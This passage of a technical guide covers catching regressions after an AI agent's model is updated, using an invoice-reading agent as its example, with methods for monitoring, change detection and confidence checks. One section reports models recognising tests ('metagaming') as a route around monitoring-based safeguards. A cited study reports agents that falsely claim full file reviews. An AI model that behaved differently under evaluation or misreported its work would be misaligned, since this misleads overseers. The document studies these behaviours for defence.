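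When one run per task was picked at random, as a team with a small budget might do, only 87 of the 202 reliable regressions across all nine comparisons appeared as a change from right to wrong. Another 88 tasks changed from right to wrong without being reliably worse. A single run therefore missed more than half of the reliable regressions, and about half of the apparent regressions it showed were doubtful.

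Running each task fifty times is rarely practical, but fewer runs may be enough. Cacioli estimates that three runs per question give a reliability of 0.90, on a scale where 1 means no noise.

Repeated runs can't replace different tasks, however. Reading 20 invoices ten times each isn't equivalent to 200 independent tests, because a model that misreads a scan once will probably misread it again. If each scan always gave the same result, the correct standard error would be √10, or about 3.2, times the one calculated by treating the 200 readings as independent. *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for comparing models, cites earlier work that found a similar gap, with correct standard errors more than three times the ones that evaluators usually report.

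A sensible plan is to spend the budget on different invoices first, since these show whether the capability as a whole has declined. The owner can then rerun both versions on the invoices whose results changed, to find out which changes are real.

### Finding the step that failed

A failed task shows that something went wrong but not where. If the agent pays the wrong amount, it may have misread the scan, matched the wrong order or put the right figure in the wrong field. *AgentEval* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) scores every step of a workflow separately. It represents the workflow as a graph, with arrows from each step to the later steps that use its output. GPT-4o scores each step from 1 to 5, using different criteria for planning, choosing a tool, filling in its parameters, running it and writing the answer.

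The software goes through the steps in order. When a step scores too low, the software checks whether any step that fed into it also failed. If so, it attributes the failure to the lowest-scoring of those steps; if not, it marks the current step as the root cause. For example, when the invoice agent misreads a scan, the matching and the payment may also fail, but both failures trace back to the misreading. In the workflows that Guo and colleagues studied, 63% of failed steps had inherited their failure from an earlier step.

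To test whether the software detects regressions, researchers simulated six kinds of update in three workflows: customer service, data analysis and document processing. Of the regressions it reported, 88% were real (precision), and it found 94% of all the real ones (recall). It correctly passed a harmless rewording of the prompt, and when an update removed a tool that one step needed, it traced the regression to that step. But the test covered only 18 combinations of update and workflow, so one more mistake would shift either figure by several percentage points.

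On 150 tasks that experts had annotated, AgentEval found 89% of the failing steps, while a judge that saw only the final result found 41%. Part of that gap exists because such a judge can't see an early failure that leaves no trace in the result. The same judge found 67% when it scored each step without the graph, which is a fairer baseline for measuring what the graph adds. AgentEval named the correct root cause in 72% of cases, and human experts agreed with each other in 81%.

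The software's record in practice is more mixed. During a four-month trial with 18 engineers, it raised 23 alarms before releases, of which the teams judged 8 genuine, 12 borderline and 3 false. One case from the trial shows why each capability needs its own pass mark. A change to a document-processing agent raised its average performance by 2 points but lowered its performance on long documents by 11, and only a separate set of unusual cases revealed the loss.

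### When the agent decides differently

An update can also change how often the agent acts, stops or asks for help. Abbas and colleagues propose a simple measure of this. Let *g*ₒₗ𝒹(*x*) be the kind of outcome that the old version chooses for request *x*, such as answering, abstaining, escalating or authorising an action. The drift between the versions is

*D* = P(*g*ₒₗ𝒹(*x*) ≠ *g*ₙₑᵥᵥ(*x*)),

which the owner estimates as the share of test requests where the two choose different outcomes. If the old version escalated 30 of 1,000 invoices and the new one pays 20 of those but otherwise makes the same choices, *D* is 2%. The measure needs no right answers, so it also suits shadow runs.

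*D* misses any change within the same kind of outcome. If the new version reads €7,100 instead of €1,100 and schedules the payment, both versions pay, so the invoice adds nothing to *D*. All 30 extra misreadings a day could go unnoticed. Abbas and colleagues therefore recommend pairing the measure with a check of correctness. *D* also treats 20 escalations that turn into payments the same as 20 payments that turn into escalations, although the former are far more worrying. The owner should count each kind of change separately and compare the old version with itself, since random variation alone can produce some drift. Abbas and colleagues report no experiments, so nobody has yet shown how much drift is normal.

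### Narrow coverage and unreliable graders

A canary evaluation covers only the capabilities on the list and the conditions that the tests reproduce. For instance, one of the faults in Claude Code appeared only in sessions that had been idle for an hour, so a set of short, fresh tasks would have missed it. Owners can widen the coverage by sampling tasks from logs and turning every incident into a new test, but some gaps will remain. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) acknowledges that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings.

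The choice of grader can also make results misleading. In Xu and Wu's instruction-following test, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 3.9 points below GPT-5.5 under strict rules, but only 0.04 points below when the grader tolerated small differences in format. Comparing the two scores helps to separate a change of format from a lost skill.

When a language model does the grading, an update to the grader can look like a change in the agent. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) compared how five pairs of old and new models graded essays. In every pair, the new model was stricter or more lenient than the old one by more than chance would explain, and the direction varied even within one company's models. Owners should therefore keep the grader's version fixed. If the provider withdraws that version, they can have the new grader regrade the old agent's stored answers, so that the old and new agents are judged by the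 same standard. Amounts and account numbers don't need a model grader, because a program can compare the agent's output with the known value.

### Models that recognise a test

A model may also behave differently because it recognizes that it is being tested, which is usually called evaluation awareness. OpenAI advises interpreting the absence of failures in GPT-6 Astra's alignment tests alongside its findings on evaluation awareness. It uses "metagaming" to mean reasoning about grading or oversight that lies outside the task itself, and says this isn't harmful in itself but is a prerequisite for getting around safeguards based on monitoring or training. It adds that the reasoning may stop appearing in the model's written thoughts, so a lack of visible signs is weak evidence that the model hasn't recognized the test.

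How much test recognition affects the results depends on the capability. A model that can't read a faint scan won't read it correctly just because it recognises a test, although it might take more care. But a model may be able to stop and to report obstacles, yet do both less often in ordinary work than in a test it recognises. Recognition could therefore most distort the tests of safe behaviour, which are also the tests a fail-safe design most depends on.

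Owners can make the test harder for the model to recognise by using real invoices instead of invented ones, with the usual prompt, tools and delays. An account named "Test Supplier" or a bank that answers instantly would reveal the test. OpenAI took a similar approach with GPT-6 Astra, using internal traffic from its coding agent, Codex, to simulate deployment and try to forecast misbehaviour. A shadow run on live requests is even more realistic, at least until the model first attempts an action that the harness doesn't carry out.

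A more capable model may still recognise a realistic test from subtler clues. The owner can compare how often the agent stops or reports an obstacle in the test and in similar live cases. If it reports every damaged attachment in the test but only 80% of those that clerks later find in real emails, the test doesn't reliably predict live behaviour, whether or not the model recognised it as a test.

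## How soon can a decline be detected in live operation?

Because a test may not predict live behaviour, the owner also has to watch the agent at work, checking separately whether the model has changed and whether performance has fallen. A change can be harmless, as when a provider moves the model to new chips and the agent reads invoices as accurately as before. Performance can also fall while the model stays the same, for instance when a large supplier starts sending phone photographs instead of PDFs. An automatic check for changes costs almost nothing to run. Measuring performance usually takes people who know the right answers, so detecting a change is mainly useful for deciding when to assign more of them.

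### Detecting a change behind the same name

A language model assigns a probability to every token that could come next, and some services return the logarithms of the highest ones, known as log probabilities. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, use them to monitor a service with almost no text:

1. Send the prompt "x" and request one token of output, along with the log probabilities of the likeliest tokens. Repeat this *N* times, and collect another *N* responses later.
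2. For each token, average its log probability over the earlier responses (*a*) and over the later ones (*b*). If a response doesn't list a token, use the lowest value it does list, since the true value can't be higher.
3. Average the absolute differences over all *n* tokens: *S* = (1/*n*) Σ |*aᵢ* − *bᵢ*|.
4. Shuffle the 2*N* responses into two random groups many times and recompute *S* each time. The p-value is the share of shuffles in which *S* is at least as large as the real one.

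The shuffling is necessary because log probabilities vary even when the model doesn't change. Servers process requests in batches, and the other requests in a batch affect how the numbers are rounded. The shuffles show how large a difference this noise can produce by itself.

Chauvin and colleagues tested the method on 290 altered copies of five small open models. They made the copies by training the models further, adding noise to their weights, or deleting some of their weights. The method reached an AUC of 0.915, meaning that an altered copy produced a larger *S* than an unaltered one about 91.5% of the time. A test with 100 algebra questions reached 0.878. At GPT-4.1's prices, a year of hourly checks would cost $0.14 per endpoint (one model at one provider) with log probabilities and $332 with the algebra questions.

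The researchers then queried 189 endpoints from ten providers every hour for over four months. Nobody outside the providers knew whether a model had really changed, so the researchers flagged a change only when the difference between one day's responses and the next exceeded the endpoint's usual level by 12 standard deviations. They found 37 suspected changes. Of these, 34 were in open-weight models, which anyone can download, partly because most of the endpoints served such models. Two of the providers they contacted declined to give details, though one of them, Nebius, said it makes changes regularly.

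The method works only where a service returns log probabilities. On OpenRouter, a gateway to many model services, only 23% of the endpoints that responded did so. A one-token test also can't detect a fault that appears only in long sessions, such as the Claude Code bug that deleted the model's reasoning. It could also miss rare faults. When Anthropic's systems sent 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests to the wrong servers, a monitor making one request an hour would have reached those servers on only about one day in six, assuming each request was routed independently. Even on those days, one odd response among 24 would barely have changed the average.

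For services that hide log probabilities, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, look for prompts where two tokens almost tie as the model's first choice. Customers can often set a temperature *T*, which controls how randomly the service picks a token. If two tokens compete and their scores differ by *d*, the service picks the higher one with probability

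P = 1 / (1 + e^(−*d*/*T*)).

Suppose an update creates a gap of 0.01 between the logits of two tied tokens. At a temperature of 1, the favored token's probability rises from 50% to 50.2%, which nobody would notice. At a temperature of 0.001, it rises to 99.995%, so a prompt that used to give two different answers now almost always gives the same one.

To find such prompts, the software sends many very short prompts three times each at temperature zero and keeps those that produce different answers. It records 50 answers to each of five prompts as a reference and later collects three new answers to each. Three answers to one tied prompt all agree by chance a quarter of the time, so agreement on a single prompt is weak evidence of a change. All five prompts would each get three matching answers by chance only about once in 1,000 checks.

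With hourly checks, this method reached an AUC of 0.9 at a cost of about $2.20 a year. In a 23-day trial on 53 commercial endpoints, it detected eight lasting changes. One matched a public notice from the provider Together AI, which had redirected requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a different, 14-billion-parameter model.

An owner who uses an open-weight model can also compare the service with a trusted copy on their own hardware. In *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) send each of 100 ordinary prompts once to the service and 100 times to the local copy. They score every response by how highly the local model ranks its tokens, then find where the service's response falls among the 100 local ones. If the two models are the same, these positions are spread evenly. The prompts look like normal traffic, so a dishonest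 provider can't easily single them out and answer them with the genuine model. But the test detected 4-bit compression of three small models only some of the time, and 8-bit compression hardly at all.

### A change is not always a fault

All of these methods detect differences, including harmless ones. In *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked 16 models, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, to make simple choices such as picking a letter or a colour. They then compared the pattern of answers with a stored reference. An audit took 250 requests and cost less than five cents for each of the four models they priced. It distinguished the models well, but it also raised an alarm at least 99% of the time when the researchers kept the same DeepSeek model and only added an instruction, such as to answer in lower case.

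A change in configuration still matters to the owner because the canary evaluation tested the old one. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, argue that a test result is of little use if nobody can tell whether the system in service is the one that passed. Neither the model's name nor the provider's own labelling is enough to tell. Over two months, they sent the same request to six OpenAI model names, 69,600 times in all, and recorded a field called system_fingerprint, which OpenAI describes as identifying the configuration that answered. Each name returned between 37 and 223 different values. Even for dated versions, which customers treat as fixed, no single value covered more than 18.8% of the responses, so an alarm triggered by changes in this field would go off constantly.

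A stronger solution is attestation, in which protected hardware signs each response to certify the exact weights and settings that produced it. This requires the provider's cooperation, and the infrastructure for it doesn't yet exist at commercial scale. Until then, the owner can record a behavioural fingerprint, such as the log probabilities for "x", on the day the model passes its canary evaluation. If the fingerprint later changes, the owner should rerun the evaluation and recalibrate any monitor tuned to the old model. A provider that recognised the probes could still evade this check, but most changes are routine maintenance that nobody is trying to hide.

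### A test that stays valid however often one looks

To check whether performance has fallen, the owner can have clerks audit a random sample of invoices every day. It is hard to decide when the errors justify an alarm. An ordinary test with a 5% false alarm rate, run on each working day's sample, would raise about one false alarm a month.

The running score from the sequential canary test can be used to detect a decline in live operation. The score starts at 1, and each misread invoice multiplies it by 4, while each correctly read one multiplies it by 0.96/0.99. In live monitoring, the test has no lower limit at which to stop, so it runs until there is an alarm.

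While the error rate stays at 1%, the average multiplier is

0.01 × 4 + 0.99 × (0.96/0.99) = 1.

The score therefore behaves like a gambler's money in a fair game. Ville's inequality, which the mathematician Jean Ville published in 1939, limits the chance that such a gambler ever gets rich:

P(the score ever reaches 1/α) ≤ α.

Suppose a gambler starts a fair game with €1 and stops on reaching €100. The chance of getting there is at most 1%, because otherwise the game would pay out more than €1 on average. An alarm at 100 therefore has at most a 1% chance of ever going off while the agent is healthy, even if the owner checks the score after every invoice for years.

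The guarantee depends on knowing the healthy error rate. If the true rate is 1.5%, the game slightly favours the gambler, and the limit on false alarms rises from 1% to about 10%. *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier method by Podkopaev and Ramdas that allows for this uncertainty. It raises an alarm only when a cautious low estimate of the live error rate exceeds a cautious high estimate of the healthy rate.

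### How many errors get through before the alarm?

Once the error rate has risen to 4%, each audited invoice raises the logarithm of the score by an average of

0.04 × ln 4 + 0.96 × ln(0.96/0.99) ≈ 0.0259.

The alarm goes off when the logarithm reaches ln 100, or about 4.605, which takes 4.605/0.0259 ≈ 178 audited invoices. If clerks audit 50 invoices a day, that takes 3.6 days. The agent misreads 30 more invoices a day than before the update, so by then it has misread about 107 extra invoices, and the clerks have seen only about five of them.

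| Invoices audited per day (of 1,000) | Days until the alarm | Extra misread invoices |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 17.8 | 534 |
| 50 | 3.6 | 107 |
| 200 | 0.9 | 27 |
| 1,000 | 0.2 | 5 |

These figures slightly understate the wait. The true average is closer to 200 audits because the last misreading usually pushes the score well past 100. The wait also varies widely, with a standard deviation of about 140 audits.

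The number of extra errors depends on the share of invoices that clerks audit:

extra misreadings ≈ 0.03 × 178 / audited share ≈ 5.3 / audited share.

If clerks audit 5% of invoices, the agent processes about 3,560 invoices before the alarm. The owner should decide how many bad payments the company can accept and set the audit share from that number. If the limit is 20, clerks need to audit about 27% of invoices, at least for the first days after an update. The company could also schedule payments a week ahead, so that staff can still cancel most of the bad ones when the alarm comes.

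A smaller decline can do more damage because it takes longer to detect. If the error rate rises only to 2%, the score tends to shrink, and the alarm may never go off. A score designed for a 2% error rate, with multipliers of 2 and 0.99, would need about 1,180 audits, or 23.5 days, to detect the decline. By then the agent would have misread 235 extra invoices, more than twice as many as with the larger decline. The owner can run both scores and use their average, which is still a fair game. Using the average delays detection of a rise to 4% by at most about 27 audits.

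A long healthy period also delays detection because it drives the score down. After 1,000 audits at a 1% error rate, the score is typically so low that it would take about 640 audits at a 4% error rate to bring it back to 1. The owner can reset the score whenever the model's fingerprint changes. For changes that nobody notices, the Shiryaev–Roberts procedure keeps the score from sinking far by starting it at 0 and adding 1 before each multiplication. While the agent is healthy, this score grows by an average of 1 per audit, so it takes at least 10,000 audits on average to reach 10,000. With 50 audits a day, an alarm set at 10,000 produces a false alarm no more than once every 200 days on average.

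*WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar score that doesn't require the old error rate. It ranks each new error by size among the earlier ones. If nothing has changed, every rank is equally likely. The score is designed to grow if large errors become more common, so an unusually large error multiplies it by up to 1.5, and an unusually small one can halve it. With false alarms limited to 1%, the method detected harmful changes in three datasets after about 115 to 190 observations on average, compared with 475 to 813 for Podkopaev and Ramdas's method.

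Prinster and colleagues also try to identify the cause, using a second test on the inputs alone. If errors grow while the inputs look the same, they infer that the relationship between inputs and correct answers has changed, as when a new microbe makes an illness more severe in children. This inference assumes that the model hasn't changed. An update that makes the invoice agent worse at reading scans would produce the same pattern, so the owner needs to rule out a model change first.

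### When correct answers arrive late or never

So far, the clerks have known the right answer on the day of the audit. If they had to wait 30 days for the supplier's statement to confirm a reading, the alarm would come after about 34 days and 1,000 extra misreadings. Solozobov (2026), in *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, calls this wait the blind period and simulates it with about 590,000 card transactions. Monitoring without the true outcomes detected every simulated change in the transactions themselves but missed the cases where only the pattern of fraud had changed.

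A model update creates the same difficulty. It changes the model but not the invoices, so a monitor that checks only invoices cannot detect it.

This also limits the method that Amoukou and colleagues propose for detecting a decline without correct answers. They train a second model to predict the size of the first model's error from the input alone. Using old cases with known answers, they choose a cut-off for the predicted error above which most cases really do have large errors. In live operation, they track the share of cases above the cut-off and raise an alarm when it clearly exceeds the old rate of large errors. The predictor can be quite inaccurate, because it only has to separate bad cases from good ones. In their tests it explained less than 30% of the variation in errors, yet it typically caught between 40% and 90% of the large ones.

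The guarantee against false alarms assumes that cases the predictor flags but the model handles well don't become more common. The experiments changed the mix of inputs but not the model. Suppose an update makes the invoice agent misread faint scans that it used to read correctly. The predictor learned from the old model's errors, so it still rates those scans as safe, the flagged share doesn't change, and there is no alarm. If the update instead fixes an old weakness, the assumption fails because the predictor keeps flagging invoices that the agent now reads well. A batch of those invoices could trigger a false alarm.

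If the predictor is the model's own confidence, it can at least change when the model does, but the update may also have made that confidence less reliable. When confidence is well calibrated, meaning that it matches how often the model is right, an average of 99% implies a 1% error rate. An updated model that misreads 4% of invoices but still averages 99% confidence would look as good as the old one. Solozobov points out that such estimates tend to be too favourable just when the owner most needs accurate ones.

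A small number of correct answers makes monitoring much more robust. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, combine a few audited cases with predictions for the rest. In its simplest form, their estimate is

error rate = predicted rate on unaudited cases + (true rate − predicted rate on audited cases).

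Suppose a second model rereads the invoices and marks 38 of the 950 unaudited ones (4%) as wrong. Among the 50 audited invoices, the clerks find two errors (4%), but the second model marks only one (2%). The second model is finding too few errors, so the difference is added to its estimate of the error rate, giving 4% + (4% − 2%) = 6%.

The correction works however bad the predictor is, provided that the clerks choose invoices at random. If they audited only suspicious ones, the correction wouldn't apply to the rest. The predictor can even be the updated model itself. If that model confirms all its own mistakes, both predicted rates are zero, and the estimate is the error rate that the clerks found. The owner loses the extra speed, but the limit on false alarms still holds.

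Adding unlabelled cases speeds up detection modestly. Zhang and colleagues monitored a small question-answering model with one labelled case and 15 unlabelled cases per step. Its error rate passed the permitted level at step 280. The alarm came at about step 500, compared with 530 when they used the labelled cases alone. With GPT-4.1 as the predictor and a variable weight on its predictions, the alarm came at about step 450. These tests allowed a 25% chance of a false alarm, compared with 1% in the invoice example, and a stricter limit would delay the alarm in every version.

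Both this method and the one without correct answers test the average error rate since monitoring began, so a long period with few errors can hide a new decline. After 100 days at 1%, the agent's error rate could stay at 4% for 50 days before the overall average passed 2%. The owner therefore has to restart the calculation whenever the model changes.

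## Can a failing run be recognised while it is under way?

Live monitoring measures an average across runs, so it reacts only after many errors. To stop one bad payment, the harness has to check each run separately before the agent takes an irreversible step.

Suppose the updated invoice agent receives a faint scan with two items, for €650 and €450, and a total of €1,100. The old version would have read it correctly, but the new one reads the total as €7,100 and is about to schedule the payment. To catch the mistake, the harness could ask the model how sure it is, compare its reading with the old version's, have a separate verifier score the step, or run a check that uses no model. Each option's evidence depends less on the updated model than the previous one's.

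### Asking the agent whether it will succeed

The simplest method is to ask the model after each step how likely it is to complete the task successfully. To decide which runs to stop, the harness needs these estimates to be lower for runs that fail. Good calibration doesn't guarantee this, because an agent that solves 35% of its tasks is perfectly calibrated if it answers "35%" on every run. The AUC measures how well the estimates separate the two groups. It is the chance that a successful run received a higher estimate than a failed one, so guessing would score 0.5.

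*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) describes three experiments on models' estimates of their own success. In one, models predicted whether they would solve each of 1,140 short programming tasks before attempting it. All of them overestimated their success rate, though most did better than chance at telling which tasks they could solve.

Another experiment tested ten OpenAI and Anthropic models on 499 tasks fixing faults in real software. The researchers asked each model for a new estimate of its chance of success after every tool call. Anthropic's Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, although the researchers had expected the estimates to improve as the models learned more about each task. Only GPT-4o became much less overconfident. The Sonnet models' AUC rose in the early steps and then fell below its starting value,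 because their confidence also rose on the tasks they were going to fail. Most of the OpenAI models got better at separating successful runs from failing ones. Models that reason at length before acting were no better than the others.

The remaining experiment tested whether models learn from failure. Each model received nine job offers in a row. It earned $1 for each job it completed, lost $1 for each one it failed, and could see the results of its earlier jobs. The researchers chose the jobs so that the model could do about half of them. Claude Sonnet 3.5 soon accepted only about half the offers and began to make a profit. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its behaviour and roughly broke even. All the models made sensible choices given their own estimates, but the estimates were too high.

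Even when models learned, they mostly became more cautious in general rather than better at picking the right jobs. That caution could still limit the damage after a regression, but the invoice agent would first have to find out about its errors, and suppliers may take weeks to report a wrong payment.

In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested three later models on 100 harder programming tasks. They asked a fresh copy of the same model to review the agent's work and estimate the chance that it was correct. In a variant, they told the reviewer to look for bugs first.

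| Model | Tasks solved | Ordinary review: average estimate | Ordinary review: AUC | Bug hunt: average estimate | Bug hunt: AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.58 | 61% | 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.51 | 62% | 0.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.55 | 47% | 0.64 |

Hunting for bugs lowered every model's estimates of the chance that a solution was correct. For GPT-5.2 Codex, the estimates fell by about the same amount on good and bad solutions, so a simple correction to the ordinary estimates would have worked at least as well. For the other two models, they fell more on bad solutions, although 100 tasks are too few to rule out chance. In one case, a plausible one-line fix failed after the ordinary reviewer had given it an 85% chance of being correct. The bug-hunting reviewer noticed that a later part of the program would discard the new data, and gave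 the fix a 25% chance.

Kaddour and colleagues also asked for estimates at a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through each run. Opus 4.5's average estimate fell from 58% to 17%, but it fell about as much on runs that later succeeded as on those that failed. An operator who stopped runs when confidence dropped would have stopped successful runs as well as failing ones. Gemini 3 Pro was an exception, as its AUC rose from 0.49 to 0.64 by the halfway point.

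A check with an AUC of around 0.6 is of little use to the invoice agent. If the estimates for good and bad runs follow bell curves of equal width, a check with an AUC of 0.60 that flags 5% of correctly read invoices catches only about 10% of the misread ones. After the update, it would catch 4 of the 40 misreadings a day and raise 48 false alarms. With an AUC of 0.85 it would catch 43%, and it would need an AUC of about 0.98 to catch 90%, as the check in the earlier example did.

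Developers have since replaced the models in both studies, but newer ones still give unreliable accounts of their own work. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, on reviewing sets of files that fitted well within their limits. In 68% of the 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file unread. In 80% of those incomplete runs, its final report claimed a full review or didn't mention the unread files. The share ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6 Luna. These are reports rather than estimates of success, but just asking such an agent whether it had finished would often produce a false answer.

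For the faint scan, the wording of the harness's question could matter. A model asked whether €7,100 is correct may just read the scan the same way again, while a model asked for a reason €7,100 might be wrong may add up the two items and notice the discrepancy.

### How training changes what confidence means

An owner could measure how well the old model's confidence predicted its errors and use that to choose a confidence cut-off. An update can make that cut-off meaningless, even if the new model is better at the task.

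*Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) tests twelve measures of confidence on six models with up to 14 billion parameters, before and after fine-tuning them for translation, question answering or school mathematics. Some measures use the probabilities of the model's tokens, and others check whether it gives similar answers when asked repeatedly. Across 216 combinations of model, task and measure, fine-tuning made confidence worse at ranking good outputs above bad ones in 112 cases (43 statistically significant) and better in 104 (47 significant). The direction of the change could not be predicted from the original model. Which measure worked best could also change, so an owner who picked the best one for the old version might have the wrong one for the new.

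Some of these changes probably occurred because the models weren't doing the task properly before training, when their confidence may have meant little. Between the first round of training and the last, confidence still got worse in 110 cases, but only two of the declines were statistically significant. A measure may therefore work as well after a small update as before, but the owner can't know without testing it.

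What a model states about its confidence can deteriorate too. Prashant, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates*, taught a small Qwen3 model facts about invented authors. Its accuracy on questions about them rose from 53.5% to 83.5%. They then tested its stated confidence on questions about common misconceptions, using the Brier score, which is the average of

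(confidence − result)²,

where the result is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A lower score is better, and training raised it by 14.7 points. The model's accuracy on a test of such questions also fell by 13.9 points, so it may have kept its old level of confidence while making more mistakes. A training method that takes smaller steps when the error on new examples is large limited the damage to 9.1 points, with almost the same gain in accuracy.

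In extreme cases, training can reverse what a signal indicates. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trained a small Qwen2.5 agent to state how likely it was to succeed in two text games and a simulated web shop. Before training, the entropy of the agent's tokens was a better signal than its stated confidence. Entropy is high when the model spreads its probability over many possible next words. After training, stated confidence reached an AUC of 0.85 in the shop, while entropy scored 0.43, worse than chance. Entropy now tended to be lower in the runs that failed, so a harness that still relied on it would have tended to stop the wrong runs. This training targeted stated confidence, and an ordinary update may not have such a strong effect.

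Hathidara also shows that a team can easily overrate a signal. A predictor that used only the step number and the length of the agent's output, with no measure of the agent's confidence, reached an AUC of 0.80 in the shop. Evaluations should therefore compare runs at the same step. Otherwise, a signal may look useful only because it tracks how long a run has lasted.

### Comparing the new version with the old one

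If the old version is still available, the harness can compare it with the new one to find cases where the update changed the model's behaviour. Sheng and Lu counted the negative flips between Qwen2.5 and Qwen3, but they mainly wanted to know whether such a comparison could predict them.

The study covered five updates, each within one model family: Qwen2 to 2.5, Qwen2.5 to 3, Llama 3 to 3.1, Mistral 0.2 to 0.3, and Gemma 1.1 to 2. It treated a sixth, Llama 2 to 3, as a separate boundary case because the new model was so much stronger. Each version answered the questions in six benchmarks once, always choosing the most probable token. The benchmarks were two multiple-choice tests (MMLU-Pro and GPQA), two sets of mathematics problems (GSM8K and the harder MATH), and two sets of short programming tasks (HumanEval and MBPP).

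An owner could use the old version's uncertainty to list in advance the cases an update might break, but how well this works varies by benchmark. On MMLU-Pro, that uncertainty predicted the flips fairly well, with an AUC of 0.74 to 0.84 across the five main updates. On HumanEval, the AUC was 0.44 to 0.64, so the list would have been close to useless.

Sheng and Lu therefore tested signals that are available when the new version answers. For a multiple-choice question, its confidence is the probability of its preferred option. For a longer answer of *T* tokens, it is the average log probability of the tokens *yₜ*:

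confidence = (1/*T*) Σ log *p*ₙₑᵥᵥ(*yₜ*).

They also had the old version score the new version's answer, token by token. The difference is the likelihood drift:

drift = (1/*T*) Σ [log *p*ₙₑᵥᵥ(*yₜ*) − log *p*ₒₗ𝒹(*yₜ*)].

A large drift means the new version gives a high probability to an answer that the old version rates as unlikely. Suppose the new version gives the digit 7 in "€7,100" a probability of 90% and the old one gives it 2%. That digit contributes log 45, or about 3.8, to the drift. In a reply of 200 tokens, it adds only 0.019 to the average per token, so the owner should measure the drift on the amount alone.

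Sheng and Lu trained two simple predictors of flips, one using confidence alone and the other using both confidence and drift, to see whether drift improves the predictions. They tested each on questions it hadn't seen in training. The table covers only questions the old version had answered correctly.

| Benchmark | AUC of confidence alone, five updates | Change when drift is added |
|---|---|---|
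| GSM8K (mathematics) | 0.62 to 0.78 | −0.065 to +0.037 |
| MATH (harder mathematics) | 0.57 to 0.68 | −0.007 to +0.079 |
| HumanEval (programs) | 0.42 to 0.80 | −0.112 to +0.215 |
| MBPP (programs) | 0.62 to 0.79 | −0.023 to +0.103 |

Drift helped most often with programs and harder mathematics. Sheng and Lu suggest that a fluent, confident program can contain a single fatal error, which the new version's overall confidence doesn't reflect. On MMLU-Pro, confidence alone reached 0.82 to 0.85. No signal was best for every task or every update, and combining several rarely beat the best single one. An owner would therefore have to choose a signal again after each update, using tasks with known answers.

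In live operation, nobody knows which questions the old version would have answered correctly. When Sheng and Lu included all the questions, the AUC of confidence on MMLU-Pro fell to between 0.59 and 0.63, probably because confidence is also low on questions that both versions get wrong, which are errors but not flips. This matters a lot if the harness sends doubtful cases to the old version, which can correct only the flips, but less if it sends them to a clerk, who can correct either kind.

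Comparing the two versions directly worked better. For each multiple-choice question, Sheng and Lu used the Jensen–Shannon divergence to measure how much the versions' probabilities for the options differed. The divergence is zero when the probabilities are identical and highest when the versions put all their probability on different options. It identified flips with an AUC of 0.67 to 0.77 without using the right answers.

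They also tried using such signals to repair flips. In three cases, they sent the 10% of requests that looked riskiest back to the old version. Choosing requests at random would have caught about 10% of the flips.

| Update and benchmark | Flips caught by comparing versions | Flips caught by low confidence | Change in accuracy from comparing versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 to 2.5, GSM8K | 26.7% | 40.0% | −0.3 points |
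| Llama 3 to 3.1, MBPP | 30.8% | 15.4% | 0.0 points |
| Gemma 1.1 to 2, HumanEval | 29.4% | 0.0% | +1.8 points |

The old version also gets some questions wrong that the new one answers correctly, so only the Gemma update produced a clear net gain. For Gemma, comparing versions repaired only 5 of 17 flips, and the overall gain was about three tasks. Sheng and Lu chose the signals after seeing the results, so an owner who has to choose them in advance might do worse.

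All the main models had 7 to 9 billion parameters and answered without a separate reasoning phase, and none was run as an agent. Most of the signals also require the probabilities from both versions, which many commercial services hide.

The invoice agent can be checked more simply because its answer is a single number. The harness can have both versions read each scan and hold the payment if the amounts differ. For the faint scan, the old version reads €1,100 and the new one reads €7,100, so a clerk decides which is right. This catches every negative flip, because the two versions always give different amounts when only the new one is wrong. If the update fixed none of the old version's 10 daily errors, the clerk sees 30 disagreements a day, and up to 10 shared misreadings go undetected. If it fixed all 10, the clerk sees 50 disagreements a day and no misreading goes undetected.

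Comparing the new model version with the old one requires reading every invoice twice, and the provider may withdraw the old version at any time. The comparison also works badly for long tasks, where two versions can take different steps and reach equally good results.

### Scoring each step with a separate verifier

A verifier does not need the old version. It might be another language model that scores each step of a run from 0 to 1. But false alarms add up over the steps of a run, as they do when an owner tests many capabilities at once. A verifier that wrongly flags 2% of steps, independently of each other, would stop about a third of good 20-step runs.

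Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues (2026), in *E-valuator*, propose a method that limits false alarms over the whole run, whatever verifier the owner uses:

1. Collect finished runs with known outcomes, together with the verifier's scores, and divide them into two groups.
2. Use the first group to train a simple model for each step number. From the scores so far, it estimates the probability *g* that the run will succeed.
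3. Convert *g* into a ratio that shows how much more typical these scores are of failed runs than of successful ones. If π is the share of runs that succeed, then *M* = (1 − *g*)/*g* × π/(1 − π).
4. For each successful run in the second group, record the highest *M* it ever reached. Set the threshold so high that few successful runs would exceed it.
5. In live operation, recalculate *M* after every step and raise an alarm if it passes the threshold.

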